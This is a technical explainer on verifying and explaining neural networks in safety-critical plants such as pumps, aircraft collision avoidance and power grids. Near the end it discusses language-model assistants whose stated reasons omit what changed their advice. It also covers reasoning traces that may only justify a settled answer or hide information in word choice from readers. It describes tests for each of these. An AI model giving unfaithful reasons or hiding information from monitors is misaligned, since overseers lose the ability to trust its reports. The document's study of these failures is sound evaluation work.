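Each clause gets the value 1 if at least one of its parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up these values, and the specification is that the total always stays below the number of clauses. Any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof that the specification holds shows that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

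The construction also has to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The formula printed in *Reluplex* for this purpose allows 0.5, but the result still holds because requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal zero for each input x excludes all such values.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of all the others.

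### Aircraft collision avoidance

The paper "Reluplex" tested a verifier of the same name on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype had 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network took five numbers describing the distance, direction and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

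Reluplex solved eight out of eight simple problems in at most 93 seconds each, while the best general-purpose solver solved three within four hours. The ten realistic properties were much harder. One was that a distant and much slower aircraft never raises the "clear of conflict" score above a fixed limit. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours and timed out on the other four.

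Reluplex also found a real fault in one network, which should have either reported no conflict or continued to advise a weak left turn. Reluplex produced an input for which the network did neither. This confirmed a discrepancy engineers had seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers have held an annual competition for verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

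| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Power flow in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 68 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

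The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's neurons fixed. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, are tiny by comparison but include operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The people who set the transformer problems had also removed those that a simple method could already prove. The overall 94% therefore depends on how people chose the problems, and it is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a utility's network. A pump network with a dozen sensors and a few thousand weights is most like the ACAS Xu networks, which is encouraging.

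The aircraft-parts problems also resemble what a utility might want to verify. Those networks estimate from sensor data how long a component will last, and some specifications require the estimate to move in the right direction when certain readings change. The auditor would like a similar proof that the pump's score never falls as pressure rises. A verifier can analyze two copies of the network together, one with the higher pressure, although this doubles the number of neurons. The competition's new specification format can express such comparisons directly. The tools found a counterexample for each problem in a new set of 50 monotonicity problems on the ACAS Xu networks.

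### Whether to trust the verifier

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, including missing counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A faulty counterexample does little harm because running the network on it once exposes the error, but a false proof could lead operators to deploy a dangerous network.

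The organisers look for false proofs with problems whose answers they know. One set encodes logic puzzles as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and another contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. A high score is less reliable without such checks. For example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the overall winner. But the designers of those problems had filtered out most of the ones with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal false proofs.

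Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave no wrong answers in the main track, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Who or what wrote a verifier may be a poor guide to its reliability. An auditor can check a result with a second tool, but should make sure the two don't share code. SuperSimple, for instance, uses the same library of bounds as α,β-CROWN. It would be better if verifiers wrote out each proof in a form that a small, separate program could check, which the organisers call a longer-term goal.

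All these tools need the network's weights, so a provider that keeps them secret has to run the verifier itself.

### Proofs for power grids

Power-system researchers began to apply these methods to grids in 2019. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) studied neural networks that classify a grid as secure or insecure, using test systems with 9, 14 and 162 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect). One criterion was N-1 security, meaning that the grid stays within its limits if any single component, such as a line, fails. Checking every possible failure takes time, but a neural network can screen many situations quickly.

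Their 9-bus system had three generators, a wind farm and an uncertain load. A network with 150 neurons classified 98.3% of the test cases correctly but labelled 11 of 1,174 insecure situations as safe. To verify the network, they wrote each ReLU as a set of inequalities with one extra variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and gave the problem to standard optimisation software. Letting that variable take any value between 0 and 1 would give the linear bound from the small example.

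The software then searched for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the network's classification, so any smaller change was guaranteed to leave the classification the same. Such a change is a counterfactual, but ordinary counterfactual software does not provide this guarantee. A search took 5.5 seconds on average. After the researchers set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it, a search took 0.3 seconds, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. A grid operator could learn from the result, for example, that the network classifies as safe every situation in which one generator produces 50 to 100 megawatts and another produces 30 to 80.

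That guarantee covers the network's answer, not whether the grid is actually secure. The verifier could prove that the network classifies a whole region around one of the 11 misjudged situations as "safe" when that region is in fact insecure. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore checked the regions against conventional grid calculations and retrained the network on the errors they found, which improved its accuracy and robustness.

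Later work moved from classifying situations to choosing generator settings. In optimal power flow, an operator looks for the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading anything. A neural network can predict the answer quickly, but its prediction may break a limit. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated guaranteed worst cases for these violations on grids of up to 300 buses. These were up to ten times as large as the worst cases that conventional methods had found, so an auditor who relied on ordinary testing could badly underestimate the danger. The worst predictions appeared at the edges of the range of inputs used in training. Training the network on a wider range of inputs than it would meet in use reduced the worst-case violations.

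In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) built the grid's physical equations into the training, which could also lower the guaranteed worst-case violations. They used the "DC" version of the optimal power flow problem, which simplifies those equations.

The power-flow problems in the 2026 competition use the full alternating-current equations. The verifier has to show that small changes in demand around a known case never make the predicted solution break a constraint by more than a set tolerance. The constraints cover power balance at each bus, load on each line, generator output and voltage. The winner proved 62 of the 69 specifications and refuted six. But the designers tuned the tolerances and the size of the changes so that a simple search would not find a violation, and they acknowledge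 that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws. The results are good evidence that verifiers can handle power-flow networks, but they don't certify any of those networks for use in a control room. The competition includes no problems from water or rail systems.

### Writing the specification

A verifier can only prove properties that someone has specified. The pump network provably stops the pump whenever the outlet gauge reads above 9 bar, and in March it did so because that gauge was faulty. If the network had also received the second gauge's reading, and the contract had also required it never to stop the pump while that gauge read below 7 bar, a verifier would have found a counterexample before anyone installed the network. One such counterexample is a reading of 9.2 bar on the outlet gauge and 6.2 bar on the second.

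The two requirements also contradict each other at those readings, so no network could meet both. The engineers would have had to decide which gauge to believe, or what to do when the gauges disagree. Having to make that decision could be more useful than the proof. But somebody must first think of the second requirement, and verification doesn't help with that. A specification, like an explanation, can refer only to what the network receives or computes.

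A specification can also be too strict, so an auditor who rejects every network that violates it may reject networks that behave acceptably. One property in the ACAS Xu study required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated instruction when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

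Input regions are even harder to specify for camera images. An engineer can write "pressure above 9 bar" but has no formula for "every photograph of a cracked pipe". Most image specifications take one photograph and let each pixel change slightly, often by one or two steps on a scale of 255. One set in the competition covers real camera movement, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another approach is to train a second network to generate images from a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position on a taxiway, and to verify both networks together. The input region then has a clear meaning, but the proof covers only images the second network can generate.

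### The region, the version and the arithmetic

A proof about a neural network holds only for the range of inputs in its specification. For 42 of the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, but only for distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and aircraft above certain speeds. A report that shortened this to "never misses a head-on approach" would claim more than they proved.

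A proof also holds for only one set of weights. If the provider retrains the pump network after the March stop, it has to repeat the verification, even if the design is unchanged. The audit file should therefore include the proof, the hash of the weights file, the exact specification and the verifier's version. It should also list the specifications on which the verifier ran out of time, since a provider could otherwise submit only the successful proofs.

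A proof can also fail to hold for the real controller, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and controllers round. The pump network's score is exactly 1 at 9 bar with daytime flow, and the pump stops only when the score is above 1. On a controller that kept three digits, a reading of 9.004 bar would become 9.00 and the pump would keep running, which would violate the specification even though the verifier's proof was correct. Real controllers round far more finely, so the gap would be tiny, but it could still violate a specification that has no margin.

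The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a specification while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers specified the software used to run the networks and required counterexamples to lie inside the stated region, with no tolerance. They still put results within 0.0001 of the limit in a separate class and concede that no rule fully settles these borderline cases.

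An auditor can avoid most of this by asking how large a margin the proof leaves. In the small example, the linear bound leaves no margin, while the split shows a margin of 0.1, far larger than any likely rounding error. A margin also matters if the provider uses cryptographic proofs, because those apply to a whole-number version of the network.

### The plant and the control room

A proof about the network covers one calculation, while the harm in March developed over four hours as the tank drained. To prove that the tank never runs dry, an engineer also needs a model of the tank that includes its current level, the inflow from the pump and the most water the district might use. The verifier then has to show that if the tank is above the safe level now, it will still be above it a minute later, whatever the network does. Applying that result to each successive minute extends the proof to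 any length of time.

Such proofs are possible for small systems. One set of problems in the competition covers nine control tasks with two to six quantities to track, and three tools solved all 12 of its problems. Another set covers the stability of a small drone, using a second neural network to imitate the drone's movements. Only two tools solved all 80 of its problems, and their proofs apply to the imitation. A proof remains valid but no longer describes the real system if the imitation is inaccurate, or if the district uses more water than the engineer assumed. Katz and colleagues also left open whether following the verified advice would keep aircraft apart.

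Formal verifiers cannot yet handle large language models. The networks in the competition's set of small vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the problems in that set. A control-room assistant with 32 billion parameters is more than 400,000 times larger. Two other sets include vision transformers in larger networks, but only four or five input numbers vary in those sets.

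The competition includes a set of text problems, in which a language model turns each sentence into numbers and a small network with 128 hidden neurons uses them to assign the sentence to one of two classes. One use is to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. The verifier examines only the small network, over input regions that contain several rewordings of the same sentence. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, finding counterexamples in 662. Nobody has a formula that defines good advice to a grid controller, and an operator would need one even with a much faster verifier.

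### A simple monitor that can overrule the network

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and put a simple program between it and the motor. This program, a run-time safety monitor, checks each command against a few rules. For the pump, with a second gauge installed, the rules might be:

| Outlet gauge | Second gauge | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Any reading | Below 7 bar | Keeps the pump running and alerts the operator |
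| Above 10 bar | Above 10 bar | Stops the pump |
| All other combinations | | Follows the network |

An auditor can verify this table by reading it. Whatever the network computes, the pump never stops while the second gauge reads below 7 bar, and it always stops when both gauges read above 10. The provider can keep the network's weights secret and retrain it every week without affecting either guarantee. At 02:10 the second gauge would have shown 6.2 bar, so the pump would have kept running and the district would have kept its water. An auditor could also use the log of overruled commands, which records each time the network issued a command that the rules forbid.

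The monitor guarantees nothing at pressures between 7 and 10 bar. If the outlet gauge reads 3 bar too high while the true pressure is 7.5, the network can still stop the pump unnecessarily. Narrowing the range would leave the network with less to decide, and if the range became narrow enough, the utility would hardly need the network. Statistical tests can estimate how often false stops happen within the range.

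The monitor also depends on its own instruments. Suppose the main really is blocked and the pressure rises to 9.5 bar, but the second gauge reads 6.5 bar, which is 3 bar too low. The monitor then overrides a correct command to stop, and the main may burst. The utility has replaced one single point of failure with another. A third gauge and a majority vote would help, as long as the gauges don't all fail for the same reason.

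A monitor also needs a safe fallback. If the gauges disagree, running the pump may burst the main and stopping it will eventually empty the tank, so no fixed rule avoids both hazards. The best choice depends on how full the tank is and how soon a technician can arrive, and working that out again requires a model of the plant.

A power company could check a network's decisions in a similar way, with conventional calculations. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest letting the network screen many possible situations and running a full calculation only on those it flags as critical. This saves a lot of computing, but the company would never run the full calculation on a dangerous situation that the network had called safe. In their 9-bus test, there were 11 such situations, and these were the most important ones to catch.

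## Explanations with a logical guarantee, and models simple enough to read

A verifier can also explain a decision by proving that a few readings were enough to determine it, whatever the others had been. For the stop at 02:10, the pressure reading alone was enough. An attribution, by contrast, gives every reading a share of the score. The utility could also have chosen a model that people can read directly, which would have made some of these explanations unnecessary.

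### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the output. If those inputs keep their actual values, the model gives the same output for every possible combination of the others. The set also contains nothing superfluous, so taking out any one input would break the guarantee. With v for the actual readings, x for any possible readings and κ for the model's decision, a set X gives the guarantee if

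for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) give a simple way to find such a set in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*:

1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Free one input and ask a verifier whether the output can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the input free. If it can, fix the input again.
4. Do the same for each remaining input. Those still fixed at the end form the explanation.

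In the pump case, letting the flow vary doesn't change the decision, because the pressure term alone is 1.1, above the limit of 1. If the pressure could vary too, the pump could keep running, for instance at 6 bar and 80 litres a second. The pressure therefore has to stay fixed, and the explanation is the pressure of 9.2 bar alone.

The method also distinguishes the two alarm rules that had identical Shapley values. Both signals, flow and pressure, are on. Under "alarm if both", freeing either signal could silence the alarm, so the only explanation contains both. Under "alarm if either", the algorithm can free flow because pressure is enough to keep the alarm on, but it can't then free pressure too, so the explanation is pressure alone. If it had freed pressure first, the explanation would have been flow alone. This rule therefore has two explanations, and each run finds one.

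A provider could submit whichever of the two explanations it preferred. Asking for every explanation isn't always practical, because an alarm triggered by any six abnormal sensors out of 12 has 924 explanations when all 12 are abnormal. The auditor can instead specify the order in which the algorithm frees the inputs.

Deletion takes one verifier call per input, so the full pump network would need about a dozen calls. No input can be removed from the resulting explanation without losing the guarantee, but a different explanation might have fewer inputs. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, finding the smallest explanation can take exponentially many calls.

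A contrastive explanation answers the opposite question. It is a smallest set of inputs that could change the output if they were free and all the others stayed fixed. For the two alarm rules, the explanations are:

| | Alarm if both | Alarm if either |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | Flow and pressure together | Flow alone, or pressure alone |
| Contrastive | Flow alone, or pressure alone | Flow and pressure together |

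Every abductive explanation must share at least one input with every contrastive one. Otherwise, fixing the inputs in the abductive explanation would leave all the inputs in some contrastive explanation free to vary, and the output could change. A program that has every explanation of one kind can therefore work out every explanation of the other. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this result to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. A contrastive explanation names only the inputs to change (for the pump, the pressure), while a counterfactual also gives a value, such as 8.4 bar.

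### The logical case against Shapley scores

Marques-Silva and Huang call an input irrelevant if it appears in no abductive explanation of the decision. They argue that Shapley scores can mislead people because an irrelevant input can get a higher score than a relevant one.

Flow is irrelevant to the March stop in this sense, although its Shapley share was 0.3 with the daytime baseline. The mismatch is fairly harmless, because the share described the model's score and the abductive explanation describes its decision. If the shares are calculated for the decision instead, with 1 for "stop" and 0 for "run", the same baseline gives pressure a share of 1 and flow a share of 0.

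Explaining the decision doesn't always remove the problem, though. Marques-Silva and Huang's main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs, which could describe a gauge-fault alarm. The alarm sounds if maintenance mode is off and exactly one of three gauges reads high. Suppose maintenance mode is off and all three gauges read normal, so the alarm is silent. The gauge readings alone guarantee the silence, and maintenance mode is irrelevant. But if all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely, maintenance mode gets the largest Shapley score, 0.172, while each gauge gets −0.120.

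This happens because Shapley values also include comparisons made before anyone has read the gauges. Of the 16 possible combinations, 3 trigger the alarm, and learning that maintenance mode is off raises this share to 3 of 8. The mode stops mattering once someone has read all three gauges, but the earlier comparisons still count towards its Shapley value.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant input had the largest score. Of all the individual combinations, about 10% had the first problem and about 0.2% had the second. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of inputs.

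Engineers don't pick alarm rules at random from all possible functions, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in plants. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the objection that its examples are artificial, and replies that the vast number of counterexamples is comprehensive evidence. The counterexamples are good evidence that the scores *can* mislead, but not that they usually do. The paper also anticipates the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and replies that its own is well established. The definition matters in the gauge example, where all four scores would be zero with a single baseline of maintenance mode on and normal gauges.

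Relevance is also limited because it is all or nothing. An input that matters only in one unusual combination of readings counts as relevant, just like one that matters every night.

Several papers have tried to repair the scores. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws to the use of average outputs, and instead gives an input credit when adding it to a set of inputs makes that set sufficient for the decision. In the gauge example, each gauge gets 1/3 and maintenance mode gets 0. The repaired score still doesn't distinguish between the two alarm rules, because each signal gets 1/2 under both. An auditor who needs to know which rule was running has to look at the abductive explanations.

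Repaired scores can also be slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of model, so no score that respects relevance can be fast to compute in general. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the shortcomings. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the requirement that scores work for outputs that aren't numbers. This would help with a model that chooses between actions such as "open valve" and "call technician", which can't be averaged.

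### Tools for neural networks

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) made abductive explanations practical for small image networks with a tool called VeriX, described in the paper *VeriX*. It uses the deletion algorithm, but the freed inputs may move only by a set amount, which gives the verifier a smaller region to cover. Later tools use the same definition:

| Tool | Network and task | Change allowed per pixel | Pixels in explanation | Average time |
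|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 20 hidden neurons, handwritten digits | 5% | 181 | 3 minutes |
| VeriX | Small convolutional network, traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 | 14 minutes |
| FaVeX | 100 hidden neurons, handwritten digits | 20% | 83 | 48 seconds |
| FAME | Convolutional network, traffic signs | 1% | 322 | 7 seconds |
| FaVeX | 230,000 neurons, colour photographs | 6% | 731 | 7 hours |

The digit images have 784 pixels and the others have 1,024, so some explanations cover most of the image. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the networks, computers and allowed changes all differ.

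The order in which the tool frees the pixels has a large effect on the size of the explanation. Wu and colleagues free the pixels that least affect the network's confidence first. On the digits, this gave explanations of 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. They also tested Anchors, a sampling method without a formal guarantee, which took only 13 seconds but gave explanations of 495 pixels. They overlaid each of 100 Anchors explanations on up to 1,000 other images, and the network's original answer stayed the same every time for only 37 of them.

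In their most realistic test, Wu and colleagues explained the outputs of a network that uses a camera on the wing to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The explanations included the centreline, a more distant line and an empty area at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues think the network has to check that this area contains no line. An engineer who looked only for highlighted markings might have dismissed those pixels as noise.

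Researchers have since found several ways to save time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first proves an explanation on a smaller, simplified network, and the guarantee carries over to the original. The method then adds detail back to the simplified network until the explanation can't shrink any further. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels in one step. Inputs that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together, as with the two signals under "alarm if either", so the method bounds the joint effect of the whole group.

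For one traffic-sign network, FAME took 7 seconds, while VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, took 185. FAME's explanations were also slightly smaller. Boumazouza and colleagues report that FAME's explanations were consistently smaller, but for one of the four networks they averaged 333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+.

Very large networks are still a problem. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested their tool FaVeX on a network with 230,000 neurons. In seven-hour runs on photographs, the verifier never found a change that would alter the network's answer. It ran out of time on all 731 pixels, so the runs didn't show how many of them belong in the explanation. To address this, they report undecided pixels separately and let them vary in later steps. This took under two hours per photograph, and on average found a changed answer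 for 467 pixels and left 266 undecided. They averaged these results over only three photographs.

All these tests used images, but plant networks are often easier to verify. If each verifier call for the pump network took as long as the competition allowed for an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the 12 calls would take under half an hour. A detector that reads the last 50 values from each of 51 parts has 2,550 inputs, and an explanation that listed several hundred of them would be useless to a technician. The software could instead free all 50 values from one part together. It would then need only 51 calls, and the explanation would be a list of parts.

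### What the guarantee covers

The choice of how far the freed inputs are allowed to move can change the explanation as much as the choice of baseline changes an attribution. If the pump's pressure reading is allowed to move by only 0.1 bar, the explanation of the March stop is empty, because no reading in that range would have kept the pump running. If it is allowed to move by 3 bar, the gauge's actual error, the explanation is the pressure. Wu and colleagues found the same effect with one handwritten zero, where no pixel mattered if each could change by only 1%. An auditor should set the range to the largest sensor error plausible at the plant.

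Wu and colleagues also criticise earlier explanations for covering every possible input, which they consider neither necessary nor realistic. Guarding against combinations that can't occur makes an explanation longer. Engineers can add constraints that rule out such combinations, but these may remove what an accident investigator needs. If they add the constraint that abnormal pressure never occurs without abnormal flow, the explanation for "alarm if both" shrinks to pressure alone. But a broken gauge can report abnormal pressure while the flow is normal, and the alarm would then stay silent. An auditor investigating faulty sensors should leave such constraints out.

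The guarantee also depends on the verifier. If the verifier wrongly reports a proof, the explanation may omit an input that mattered. If it times out, the explanation remains valid but may be longer than necessary. With a faster, less exact verifier, VeriX's explanations for digit images grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

Checking a finished explanation takes an auditor much less work than computing it. One verifier call, with the explanation's inputs fixed and all the others free, confirms the guarantee. To show that no input is superfluous, the provider can supply a counterexample for each, and the auditor can run these through the network. VeriX already finds these counterexamples when it computes the explanation. Such checks are an advantage over attributions when the provider has an interest in the result. But the provider can still choose a convenient explanation from several valid ones,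 and the guarantee, like a replay, can't show whether the recorded readings were true.

### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models in such settings. Doing so is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and Rudin would have engineers design models that people can interpret from the start. Besides decision trees, common types are:

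- **Rule lists** are if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides. The table for the pump's run-time monitor is close to this.
- **Additive models** compute a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so an engineer can plot every curve and inspect it.

The two-neuron pump network is an additive model, with one curve for pressure and one for flow. An auditor who plots the flow curve will see that it alone exceeds 1 when the flow drops below about 37 litres a second. If the flow fell that low one night, the network would stop the pump even with normal pressure and every gauge working. The abductive explanation of the March stop couldn't reveal this, because it covers only pressure readings of 9.2 bar.

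### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin has proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow opaque models. That prediction assumes either that an equally accurate readable model almost always exists or that a company couldn't prove that none exists. The second assumption is easier to believe, because a company can show that the readable models it tried did worse but can hardly rule out all the ones it didn't try.

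Results from plants offer only indirect evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. In Fung and colleagues' tests, the easiest detector to read was the autoregressive one, which predicts each part's reading from a weighted sum of that part's past readings. Its errors were the worst guide to which part had been tampered with. But that result measures how well the errors locate an attack, not how well the detector catches one, and a readable model doesn't have to follow each part separately as this one did.

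Making a network small enough for a verifier can also reduce its accuracy. The digit network that Wu and colleagues used for their main VeriX results classified 92% of test images correctly, and they acknowledge that much higher accuracy is easy to reach. They deliberately kept the network simple, so a small network could do better than this.

A utility can compare the options on its own data, but "similar accuracy" is a poor test for rare events. If one pump model makes one false stop in 100,000 readings and another makes two, their accuracy differs by only 0.001 percentage points, but the second makes about twice as many needless stops. The utility should therefore count false stops and missed bursts separately, and decide beforehand how many extra false stops it would accept to have a model its staff can check.

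### When a readable model is hard to read

A decision tree can become too large to read in full. The income and credit trees in Yadav and colleagues' auditing experiments each had more than 1,000 nodes. An auditor can still follow one decision through such a tree, since in a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints, each decision takes only ten questions. But judging whether all 1,024 endpoints make sense requires a verifier or a large set of tests.

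Even a short path through a decision tree can include a condition that doesn't affect the answer. In Marques-Silva and Huang's tree, the path that leaves the alarm silent tests maintenance mode and then all three gauges, although the gauge readings alone determine the answer. Someone who took the path as the explanation would think that maintenance mode had mattered. The deletion algorithm removes the extra condition. For a tree, it doesn't need a neural-network verifier, because a program can check whether any path to the opposite answer remains open.

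The inputs can also make a simple model hard to understand. The rule "stop the pump if the risk index is above 0.8" is easy to read, but the risk index might come from another neural network or a long, undocumented formula. The auditor has to trace each input back to a sensor before calling the model readable.

People who can read a model may also still miss its mistakes, as the apartment-price experiments showed. But those participants had to judge one price at a time, while an auditor has days to plot curves and try unusual readings. The result may therefore apply more to the night operator looking at a screen than to an auditor.

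### What reading can settle

An auditor can use the two-neuron formula to show by hand that the network uses only pressure and flow, that either reading alone can stop the pump, and that a higher pressure never lowers the score.

The formula doesn't show whether the flow ever falls below 37 litres a second on an ordinary night. The auditor can look that up in the data historian, but needs an engineer to say whether such a low flow endangers the main. The engineer also has to judge whether pressure should start adding to the score at 7 bar, given the age and material of the pipe. The auditor can see that the formula contains no tank level, but will recognise that as a fault only by knowing about the tank and how quickly the district empties it.

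## Language models that give their own reasons

A language model has billions of weights, so nobody can read it the way the auditor read the two-neuron formula. An operator can instead ask the model for its reasons, but experiments show that these often leave out something that changed the answer. Operators may still be tempted to file them as the explanation of the decision, because they are usually fluent and often sensible.

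Suppose the water utility has also given its control room a language-model assistant. At 02:12, two minutes after the pump stopped, the night operator asks whether to restart it. The assistant looks up the latest readings, the pump manual and the shift notes, and recommends leaving the pump off because high pressure with low flow suggests a blocked main. A day supervisor had written in the shift notes that the main probably wouldn't last the winter. The auditor wants to know whether the advice depended on the readings or on the supervisor's remark.

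### One system for the advice and the reasons

The provider's chart for the pump network came from a separate program, which the auditor could run again with another baseline. The assistant, however, generates its advice and its reasons by the same process, one token at a time. Nothing in that process ensures that the reasons match what led to the advice. If the advice comes first, the model only has to continue the text with a plausible justification.

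The assistant may also answer the same question differently the next time. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random, so runs can differ even on a machine that rounds identically every time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the stated reasons can also vary between runs, and argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence of fidelity. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which makes the assistant more consistent but may not make its reasons more accurate. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse, so the utility should test the assistant with the same request for reasons that operators will use.

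A hash of the weights largely identifies the pump network, but an assistant's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions (the system prompt), the documents it retrieves and the tools it can use. Two utilities could run an assistant with identical weights and get opposite advice. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited language models that screen job applications and treated readiness for use as a property of the whole configuration. The auditor therefore needs the prompt, the settings and the documents as they were at 02:12, including shift notes that somebody may have edited since.

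### Written reasons, traces and internal computation

A written reason is the part of the answer that justifies the advice. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text the model writes before the answer. The model generates the answer from everything written so far, so the trace can affect the advice, but a reason written after the advice cannot. An explanation of the internal computation would describe how the numbers inside the network turned the question into the advice.

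*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways a trace can mislead readers who take it as a record of the model's thinking. The model may have already settled on its answer, so that the trace only justifies it. The model may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the choice and order of words may carry information that a reader can't see.

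Each possibility needs its own test. A tester can look for after-the-fact justification by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. Cutting or altering the trace shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the trace while keeping its meaning should not affect performance, so a drop suggests that the exact wording carried hidden information. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests.

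### An attack detector that cites its evidence

Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, tested written evidence on a task close to plant operation. They used two public recordings of Modbus traffic that include staged attacks. Modbus messages carry readings and commands between SCADA software and controllers. The researchers reduced each message to six entries: its direction, its function (such as reading or writing a value), the device, the length, the time since the previous message and any error code.

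OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled the message "normal" or "critical". In a second step, the same model received the message and the fixed label, copied out the entries that supported the label, and proposed one change to an entry that should reverse the label.

GPT-4o was right about 98% of the time on both recordings. The best conventional detector scored 97.6% on one and 99.9% on the other. The first comparison needs checking because the published scores are inconsistent. They imply that about a fifth of the messages were critical in the conventional detectors' test and about two-fifths in GPT-4o's, although the paper describes a single shared test set.

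To check the cited evidence, Kong and colleagues ran the classifier again on altered messages, using the sufficiency and necessity tests familiar from attributions:

| Change to the message | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the cited entries | Label stayed the same in 95.64% of cases |
| Remove the cited entries | Label flipped in 73.15% |
| Remove them from messages labelled critical | Label flipped in 95.27% |
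| Remove them from messages labelled normal | Label flipped in 44.19% |
| Make the single change that GPT-4o proposed | Label flipped in 23.43% |

For critical messages, this is good evidence that the cited entries mattered to the label. The result is weaker for normal messages, probably because a message is normal when nothing in it looks wrong, so no particular entry has to support the label. The last row is the worst result for an operator who wants to know what would have changed the decision, since GPT-4o's own suggestion failed more than three times out of four.

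The experiment tested the copied entries but not the one-sentence rationale that GPT-4o wrote with each label. An operator would probably read that rationale first. The prompt described which patterns to treat as suspicious, so the relevant entries may have been unusually easy to pick out. Each message also had only six entries, which makes the task far simpler than finding the influential sentence in a manual and a week of shift notes.

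The tests also don't show that a label was right. The six entries leave out a message's value, so readings of 9.2 bar and 6.2 bar could produce identical strings, and evidence drawn from those strings couldn't reveal the faulty gauge. Kong and colleagues describe their records as audit signals rather than full explanations, and they acknowledge that sorting messages into two classes is probably easier than real monitoring. They put the cost of their method at $0.42 to $1.42 per 1,000 model calls, so an auditor could easily repeat it on the utility's own traffic.

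### Whether the reasons mention what changed the answer

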